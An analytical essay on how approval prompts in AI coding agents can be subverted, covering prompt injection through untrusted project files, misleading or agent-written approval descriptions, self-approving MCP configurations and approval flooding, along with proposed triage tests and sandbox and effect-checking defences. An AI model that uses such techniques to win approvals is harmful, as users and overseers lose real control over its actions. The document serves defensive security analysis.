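Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to wave through four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They hypothesize that previewing an action's effects would improve approvals, but leave this for others to test.

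### A careless user and a faulty client

The vendors also assume that if the user is responsible, the software is sound, but both can be at fault. A developer who trusts a stranger's folder without looking at it is careless, but if the client then names the wrong file in its prompt, the client is also faulty. Severity scoring already allows for this, since it covers attacks that need the user's help.

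A vendor can defend the same decision without appealing to consent. No product withstands every attacker, and a vendor may choose not to defend against one who controls a folder the user has trusted. This is a better argument than blaming the user because it doesn't depend on what the user read or understood. The argument holds only if the vendor has told users about this limit and its documentation doesn't promise the protection that the threat model excludes.

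### Reports that assume the attacker has already won

Triage teams have a practical reason to like a rule that closes a report if the user approved the action. Elastic, a search software company, estimates that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical bug bounty report. It has historically received 600 to 850 reports a year, which works out at 300 to 850 hours of work. In the first half of 2026, it saw a huge increase in AI-generated reports.

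Many such reports are worthless. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI-generated junk and only about 5% were real vulnerabilities. Curl's bounty programme had found 81 real flaws since 2019, but Stenberg stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. In a passage quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he complained of reporters who "try too hard to twist whatever they find" into a critical flaw. By April, with no money on offer, he no longer considered junk reports a problem for curl. They remain a problem for others, and ITPro reports that Google paused its bounty scheme for open-source software because the vast majority of automated submissions were not valid.

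One kind of bad report resembles the disputes about approval. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a post by a software maintainer, describes reports that assume a break-in has already happened and then present the software's normal behaviour as a flaw. In one, an attacker could read a system file through a web server if someone had already put a link to it in the server's public folder. Another assumed the attacker already had the secret key that protected the system. The maintainer writes that under such conditions "even correct behavior can be exploited".

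Vendors can say much the same about a report in which a developer trusts a hostile project and then approves the action. Google put it bluntly when it told Adversa that such users are attacking themselves.

GhostApproval also depends on a link that someone has put in a folder, but a stranger is much more likely to be able to put one there. A web server's owner controls its public folder, so a stranger normally has no way to add a link. People often use coding agents on projects they have just downloaded from strangers, and those projects can already contain the link.

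The maintainer's advice for testing reports doesn't consistently favour either side. He suggests asking reporters to demonstrate the whole attack under realistic circumstances or to give an example of how the condition could arise. Wiz, Checkmarx and Adversa could all do that. If a report depends on careless use, he would check whether the documentation and default settings are clear and secure. Adversa criticises the TrustFall dialog on these grounds, because its wording is general and "yes" is preselected.

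He also recommends subtracting the report's assumptions and seeing how much harm is left. This test helps the vendors with Mindgard's report, because someone who can change a trusted project's configuration could usually change its code as well, and the developer would probably run that code sooner or later. So the agent makes an attack that was already possible quicker and quieter. The test helps them less with Immersive's report, because the maintainer had opened the stranger's branch to review it and might never have run its code.

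Poor reports also don't justify ignoring all AI-assisted ones. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, has warned against dismissing AI-generated reports outright. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, is collecting best practices and policy templates for maintainers.

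The flood of junk reports makes hasty closures, such as Anthropic's rejection of Wiz's report within a day, easier to understand. It doesn't support the principle behind them, because Anthropic didn't dispute Wiz's facts. The principle is attractive because it is easy to apply. A triager only has to see that a dialog appeared, whereas checking whether the dialog was accurate may mean reproducing the attack.

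Vendors have more reason to worry about reports of vague prompts than reports of false ones. Almost any dialog could be clearer, so someone with an AI tool could file that complaint against every product on the market. Reports of false prompts are much harder to abuse this way because a triager can compare the file named in the prompt with the file that changed.

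## What would a defensible rule for triage look like?

A triager who checks only that a dialog appeared can close a report quickly, but may hold the user responsible for a decision they never had the chance to make. The rule below takes a little more work to apply. It combines several ideas, most of them from researchers who reported these flaws or studied how approval fails, and no vendor has adopted it.

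The rule applies once a report has shown a realistic attack that does real harm. The user's approval then counts as the user's decision only if the case passes five tests:

1. Timing: the client did nothing until the user answered.
2. Accuracy: the prompt named the real target and stated any effect that the client could work out from information it already had.
3. Match: the client ran exactly what the prompt had shown.
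4. Authorship: outsiders' material could neither word the prompt nor answer it in advance.
5. Scope: the approval covered only what the prompt stated, and lapsed when that changed.

If the case fails any test, the vendor should treat the report as a vulnerability, because the user didn't make the decision the vendor attributes to them. If it passes all five, the outcome is the user's decision and calls for hardening at most.

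### Where the tests come from

The timing test matches Wiz's advice that vendors should never write to the disk before the user has authorised it. Wiz also advised vendors to show where a link really leads, and the accuracy test extends that advice to any effect the client can determine. If the client can't determine an effect, the prompt should list it as unknown.

The match test is the easiest to state formally. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) writes it as A = A′, where A is the action the user approved and A′ is the action the client executed. Similarly, European payment regulations tie the code that approves an online payment to the amount and payee the payer sees, and a change to either cancels the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this idea to agents. It argues that an approval protects the user only if it commits to exactly the action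 that runs and an attacker who controls the agent can't produce it.

Many products don't meet that standard. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software layers that run an agent's tool calls. In four of the eight where they could measure the link between approval and action, the action could change after approval. In their simulations, attacks that swapped the action after approval always worked when the system didn't tie the approval to the action, and never worked when it did.

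The authorship test draws most heavily on Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026), which points out that in many coding agents the user approves a summary the agent itself wrote. Planted text nearly always influences what the agent proposes. The test allows this, but it requires the client to keep that text from influencing how the dialog describes the proposal or whether the user gets to answer.

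Kodathala and colleagues tested how much it matters who writes the description an approver sees. In their test, a compromised agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting something else. With a simulated approver who compared the description to the task, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% when trusted code did. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the trusted one. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test material contained placeholder text.

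None of these approvers was a person, so the figures don't show how often people would catch the attacks. One result still suggests a risk for dialogs like Claude Code's, which include a one-line description that planted text can influence. Adding a trusted description beside the agent's words didn't help a simulated approver who believed those words whenever they were on screen. The attack rate fell from 54% to 5% only when the researchers removed the agent's explanation.

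The scope test comes from Immersive and Mindgard, which both wanted trust to lapse when a project's configuration changed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example of an approval that is too broad. Alice's assistant reads an untrusted email and wants to reply. If she approves the tool that sends messages, the next message can contain anything, including a secret, but if she approves the exact reply, an injected message gets through only if it is identical to that reply.

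### When no prompt may appear

Auto-approval needs a separate rule that a vendor can't cite an approval prompt as a mitigation if the prompt may not appear. OWASP notes that many developers run coding agents with automatic acceptance on, which gives the agents the developers' full permissions with minimal oversight. Since Claude Code normally starts in auto mode, Anthropic can't dismiss a flaw that can be exploited in that mode because a user in Manual mode would have had to approve the action. It can instead cite the classifier that reviews actions, along with evidence of how often it works.

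The triager then has to find out who turned the prompts off and what that person agreed to. If the user picked a mode after reading what it allows, the decision was theirs. If a project file switched the prompts off, the user didn't make the decision, so the setting fails the authorship test. A vendor's default is somewhere in between, and the more clearly the vendor announced it, the more the vendor can rely on the user having accepted it.

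Accept-edits mode is fairly easy to judge because Anthropic states precisely which edits and commands it covers. The user has agreed to edits within those limits, and the client has exceeded its permission if it goes beyond them.

Auto mode has no such clear limits. One wrong verdict by the classifier isn't a vulnerability, since Anthropic has said the classifier makes mistakes. But if text planted by an outsider could stop the classifier from running or write its verdict, the outsider would be answering in the user's place, and the report should count as a vulnerability.

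### Holding vendors to what they advertise

Under the symmetry rule, a vendor that advertises the approval prompt as protection should accept reports that the protection fails. Anthropic lists the permission system first among Claude Code's safeguards against prompt injection, so it can't treat planted text as outside its threat model when that text gets past the permission system.

The symmetry rule also limits researchers. If the prompt showed a shell command in full and the user approved it, a report that the command wrote outside the folder describes something Anthropic never promised to prevent.

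A vendor can avoid the rule by telling users plainly that the prompt is a convenience, much as Microsoft does with User Account Control. The vendor would then no longer have to call a report a vulnerability after a failed test, but it would have to stop citing the prompt as a mitigation and offer some other boundary, such as a sandbox. A general warning that no system is completely secure shouldn't cancel a specific promise.

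The symmetry rule gives vendors a reason to promise less, and if every vendor did so, the rule would protect nobody. But a modest promise that the triage team honours is still more useful than a strong one that it doesn't, because a company choosing between products can compare what each vendor promises and add its own protection for anything the promise doesn't cover.

### The rule applied

The table applies the rule to the main disputes. Lies-in-the-Loop is Checkmarx's name for its attacks on approval prompts.

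| Case | Test failed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GhostApproval: Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity showed the link's location, not the file it pointed to | Accuracy, match | Vulnerability |
| GhostApproval: Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote first and offered a choice afterwards | Timing | Vulnerability |
| GhostApproval: Augment never asked | Timing | Vulnerability |
| Lies-in-the-Loop: the developer could see the whole command | None | User's decision |
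| Lies-in-the-Loop: a long command pushed its harmful part out of view | Authorship, on a strict reading | Vulnerability, but arguable |
| Lies-in-the-Loop: planted text influenced the client's description | Authorship | Vulnerability |
| TrustFall: the project approved its own MCP servers | Authorship | Vulnerability |
| TrustFall: the trust dialog didn't mention the servers | Accuracy, on a strict reading | Contested |
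| TrustFall on a build server: no dialog appeared | No approval to test | Vulnerability, unless the vendor had clearly warned administrators |
| Branch switching: a stranger's configuration ran under old trust | Scope | Vulnerability, but contested |
| Accept-edits mode: an ordinary edit inside the folder | None | User's decision |
| Accept-edits mode: a write outside the folder | Scope | Vulnerability |

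The GhostApproval results match what Google and Amazon did, and contradict Anthropic's refusal. Neither dialog mentioned the file that changed, so the two approvals Anthropic relied on were not a decision about it.

On a strict reading, the attacker in the long command case chose which part of the dialog the user would see, and so partly wrote the prompt. Anthropic could answer that the dialog contained the whole command. A client could avoid this dispute by disabling the approval button until the user has scrolled through the text, or by refusing to run commands too long to display.

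Anthropic would object most to the first TrustFall result. In its view, the user who trusted the folder had already accepted the settings that approved the servers. But Anthropic limits what project settings can do. According to Adversa AI, Claude Code ignores project settings that try to turn on auto mode. In March 2026, Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-33068, a flaw that let a project's settings skip the trust dialog. Anthropic distinguishes TrustFall because the project acted after the user had trusted the folder. That would be a good answer if the dialog had told the user that a project could approve its own servers.

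Adversa AI proposed three changes that would make TrustFall pass the tests. Claude Code would ignore project settings that approve servers or tool calls, show a separate MCP server dialog with "no" preselected, and ask the user once about each new server. Teams that wanted a shared set of servers would have to opt in through settings stored outside the project.

One awkward case arises in accept-edits mode when another program later runs a file the agent edited. Under the rule, as under Anthropic's bounty policy, this is the user's risk because the edit stayed within the limits the user chose. Anthropic's later decision to ask before writing such files is a good example of hardening.

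### Where people will still disagree

Prompts that are true but vague are the hardest to classify. In TrustFall, the client had the list of servers and the command for each one, so a strict reader would say it should have shown them. A vendor can answer that a trust dialog is meant to grant general permission and can't list everything.

One experiment gives some evidence on the effect of extra detail. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) split 80 volunteers evenly among four kinds of prompt and asked each person to judge 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

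| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, rearranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

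People made fewer dangerous mistakes as the prompts became more informative, but they took longer and refused slightly more harmless actions. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The participants weren't protecting their own files, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

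The experiment supports Adversa's view that vague prompts lead to bad approvals, but it doesn't show how much detail is enough. One workable standard is to count an omission as a vulnerability if the client already had the missing fact, could have stated it in a line or two, and would probably have changed a careful user's answer by doing so. TrustFall's dialog fails that standard because it could have told the user that the project would start programs with access beyond the folder. Someone who thinks every developer already expects that will still disagree. A study of what developers think the dialog means would help settle this.

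Hossain and colleagues also describe a case that the five tests handle badly. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks permission to send. The permission prompt names the right file and an approved recipient, but sending the report would break the user's instruction. If the client doesn't track which data went into the file, the case passes every test, and the rule wrongly treats it as the user's decision. A client that did track the data would have to tell the user, so a vendor could reduce what it has to disclose by tracking less data.

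The five tests can also miss flooding, where an attacker who controls the agent keeps asking until the user gives in, because each prompt may pass all five. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven runtimes, and none limited it within a run. Limits helped in their simulations, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. A sixth test might cover flooding, but it would need a cutoff for how many prompts are too many.

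Reasonable people will also differ about how long trust should last, as Immersive conceded about its own report. The scope test goes well beyond what Anthropic and Google now do, and each repeated request for approval adds to prompt fatigue. The case for asking again is strongest when a file that can start programs has changed, and weakest for ordinary source code, which developers expect to change every day.

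### When nobody can say what a command will do

The strongest objection to the rule is that a user can see the exact shell command in a prompt and still not know what it will do, because its effect depends on the files and programs it uses.

Wang distinguishes the command a user approves from its effects. Suppose the user approves a command c on a machine in state σ, which includes its settings, scripts and installed programs. The client has access to c, but the effects, E(c, σ), depend on both c and σ and may go beyond anything the approval appeared to allow.

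In one of Wang's tests on Claude Code, the user approved a command that saved changes to a project's history. In 9 of 20 runs, the project's configuration added an edited file that the user hadn't meant to include, although the client ran exactly the approved command and nobody was attacking. Wang then added a token that tied each approval to the user, agent, session, tool and exact arguments. The token stopped another agent from using the approval, but it changed the result in only one of the 20 runs in this test, because none of the details it checked had changed. The work is a draft covering one product, and Wang built the test environment to expose such gaps.

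*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* identifies a similar problem outside coding, called stale consent. A user might approve deleting all records that match a search, but the search might match many more records by the time the deletion runs.

The accuracy and match tests therefore can't protect a user from the hidden effects of an arbitrary command, so the security boundary there has to be a sandbox rather than approval. The prompt should show the command's full text and, if the command runs a project's own code, warn that its effects are unknown. If the client does that, triage should treat harm from the approved command as the result of the user's decision. But harm that gets past a sandbox the user had turned on is a vulnerability, even if the user approved the command.

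Vendors shouldn't extend this concession to every action. When an agent edits a file, the client writes the file itself, so it can determine the destination. GhostApproval involved file edits, so the difficulty with commands doesn't excuse it.

SymJack is more borderline because the developer approved an accurately quoted copy command, which makes the refusals by OpenAI and Google easier to defend. But a client can check the targets of simple file commands. In accept-edits mode, Claude Code already has to work out which paths such commands affect before it runs them without asking. It is reasonable to expect a vendor with that ability to use it in approval prompts as well.

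### What a sandbox adds

Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, reject step-by-step approval as a basis for security. They accept that it works if the user checks each command, but they say this removes the advantage of an agent that works alone, and they expect most developers to choose "allow all" sooner or later. They don't trust lists of forbidden commands either, because agents find other ways to do the same thing.

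The Terok system treats the agent, the code it writes and any text it reads as untrusted. It runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine, and keeps the safeguards outside. Its developers also conclude that secrets must stay out of the container, even the key the agent uses to contact its model, since a hijacked agent could send that key to an attacker.

A sandbox also improves the prompts that remain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code (with its sandbox on) automatically approve actions inside the sandbox and prompt the user only when an action would reach outside it. The user gets fewer prompts, and each one can name the specific access the agent wants, such as a folder or website.

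Triage becomes simpler too, because a sandbox escape breaks the vendor's promise even if the user approved every command. Disputes can still arise, as when OpenAI rejected the Codex escape partly because the flaw wasn't in the default product. Vyskočil and colleagues exclude container escapes and attacks on the underlying machine from their threat model, so Terok's users depend on other software to prevent those attacks.

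A sandbox protects what is outside it, but an agent that can edit a project can still ruin that project, and an agent with access to an approved website can send data there. A person or an automated check still has to judge actions that could cause these harms.

### Judging a command by its effects

One approach is to run the command first and judge the result before keeping it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, do this with a system called Caper. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox, then runs the command in the sandbox with network access off. It records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

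Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm. They built the second set, which has 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of those 102 tasks has a harmless twin with the same request and command, so blocking the twin is a mistake.

| System | SABER tasks harmed | Hidden-harm tasks harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
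| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes after each command | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The rows don't all use the same client. Auto mode and YoloFS ran inside Claude Code, while the no-approval runs and the main version of Caper didn't. When the researchers replaced only Claude Code's classifier with Caper, the share of tasks that ended in harm dropped to 10.0% on SABER and to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks.

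The no-approval row shows the limit of relying on a sandbox alone. In those runs, the agent worked in containers without network access and still caused harm in about a fifth of the SABER tasks. On the hidden-harm tasks, it damaged files inside the project, where it was allowed to work.

A stricter approver wouldn't have achieved the same result. When Caper's approver had the full conversation but no report of effects, it allowed harm in 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks and wrongly blocked 61.8% of their harmless twins. It couldn't tell them apart because the commands were identical. Users who see only a command have the same problem, so it is unfair to expect them to catch such harm by reading more carefully.

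The YoloFS results support the timing test. YoloFS made changes first and left the agent to undo them, which worked in some cases but couldn't recover a secret the agent had already sent. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent decided what to undo in those runs and a person might have undone more.

Caper can't be a complete answer. It can't undo effects outside the sandbox, so it has to block network access or imitate the services a command contacts. A hostile program might detect the test, delay the harm or spread it over several innocent-looking commands, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to Caper in these ways. The approver is also a language model that can misread the report. These measures work best together, with a sandbox to limit the damage, an effects report for judging what happens inside it, and an accurate prompt when an action has to leave it.

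### What vendors and protocol authors could publish

Researchers and users currently have to infer most vendors' rules from individual decisions. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, suggests that buyers ask vendors where their threat model stops for untrusted projects and whether they document refused reports where buyers can see them. Vendors could answer both in advance, starting with a list of security boundaries. The table shows what such a list might contain.

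| Control | Promise | Report to accept | Report to close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit prompt | It names the file that will change, and nothing changes first | The edit changed a different file | The user approved a harmful edit that the prompt showed correctly |
| Command prompt | It shows the whole command, but can't predict every effect | The client hid part of the command or ran a different one | The command had an effect that the client couldn't determine |
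| Trust dialog | It lists the programs that the project will start, and appears again when the list changes | An unlisted program started | A listed program did harm |
| Auto-approval mode | Only the stated actions run without asking | The client silently did something else | A permitted action did harm |
| Sandbox | Programs stay within the stated limits | A program got past them | The harm stayed inside them |

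A vendor could make weaker promises than these. For example, it might decide not to ask for approval again when a project's configuration changes. Users would then know to review new branches before opening them with the agent, and researchers would know not to expect a bounty for reporting attacks that rely on such a change.

Vendors should also publish advisories for fixes they now make silently. If a change makes a case pass a test it previously failed, users need to know the first safe version, even if the vendor calls the change hardening. Anthropic's new warning about copies through links and Cursor's decision to put the worktree command behind the trust dialog would both have qualified. Few changes to a dialog would meet this standard, so important advisories would not be buried under notices about small improvements in wording. When a vendor refuses a report, it could publish a short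 explanation or allow a CVE record that includes its objection.

Protocol authors could ask clients to declare how they obtain consent. The declaration might state which tool calls need a person's approval, which ones a classifier reviews, what the prompt shows and when an approval expires. MCP already requires clients to send their capabilities with every request, so they could include the declaration there. A server that issues refunds could then hold large ones for confirmation in its own system whenever a client declares that no person is reviewing its calls.

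The server would still have to take the client's word for it, but a false declaration would be a clear flaw in the client, whereas skipping a recommended prompt isn't. Stronger proof is possible for the most sensitive actions. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the user's phone signs the exact action, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. By their reading, none of the ten runtimes they audited produces an approval record that an outsider can verify this way. A signature would prove that the approval came from the user's device and covered that action, though the user may not have read it.
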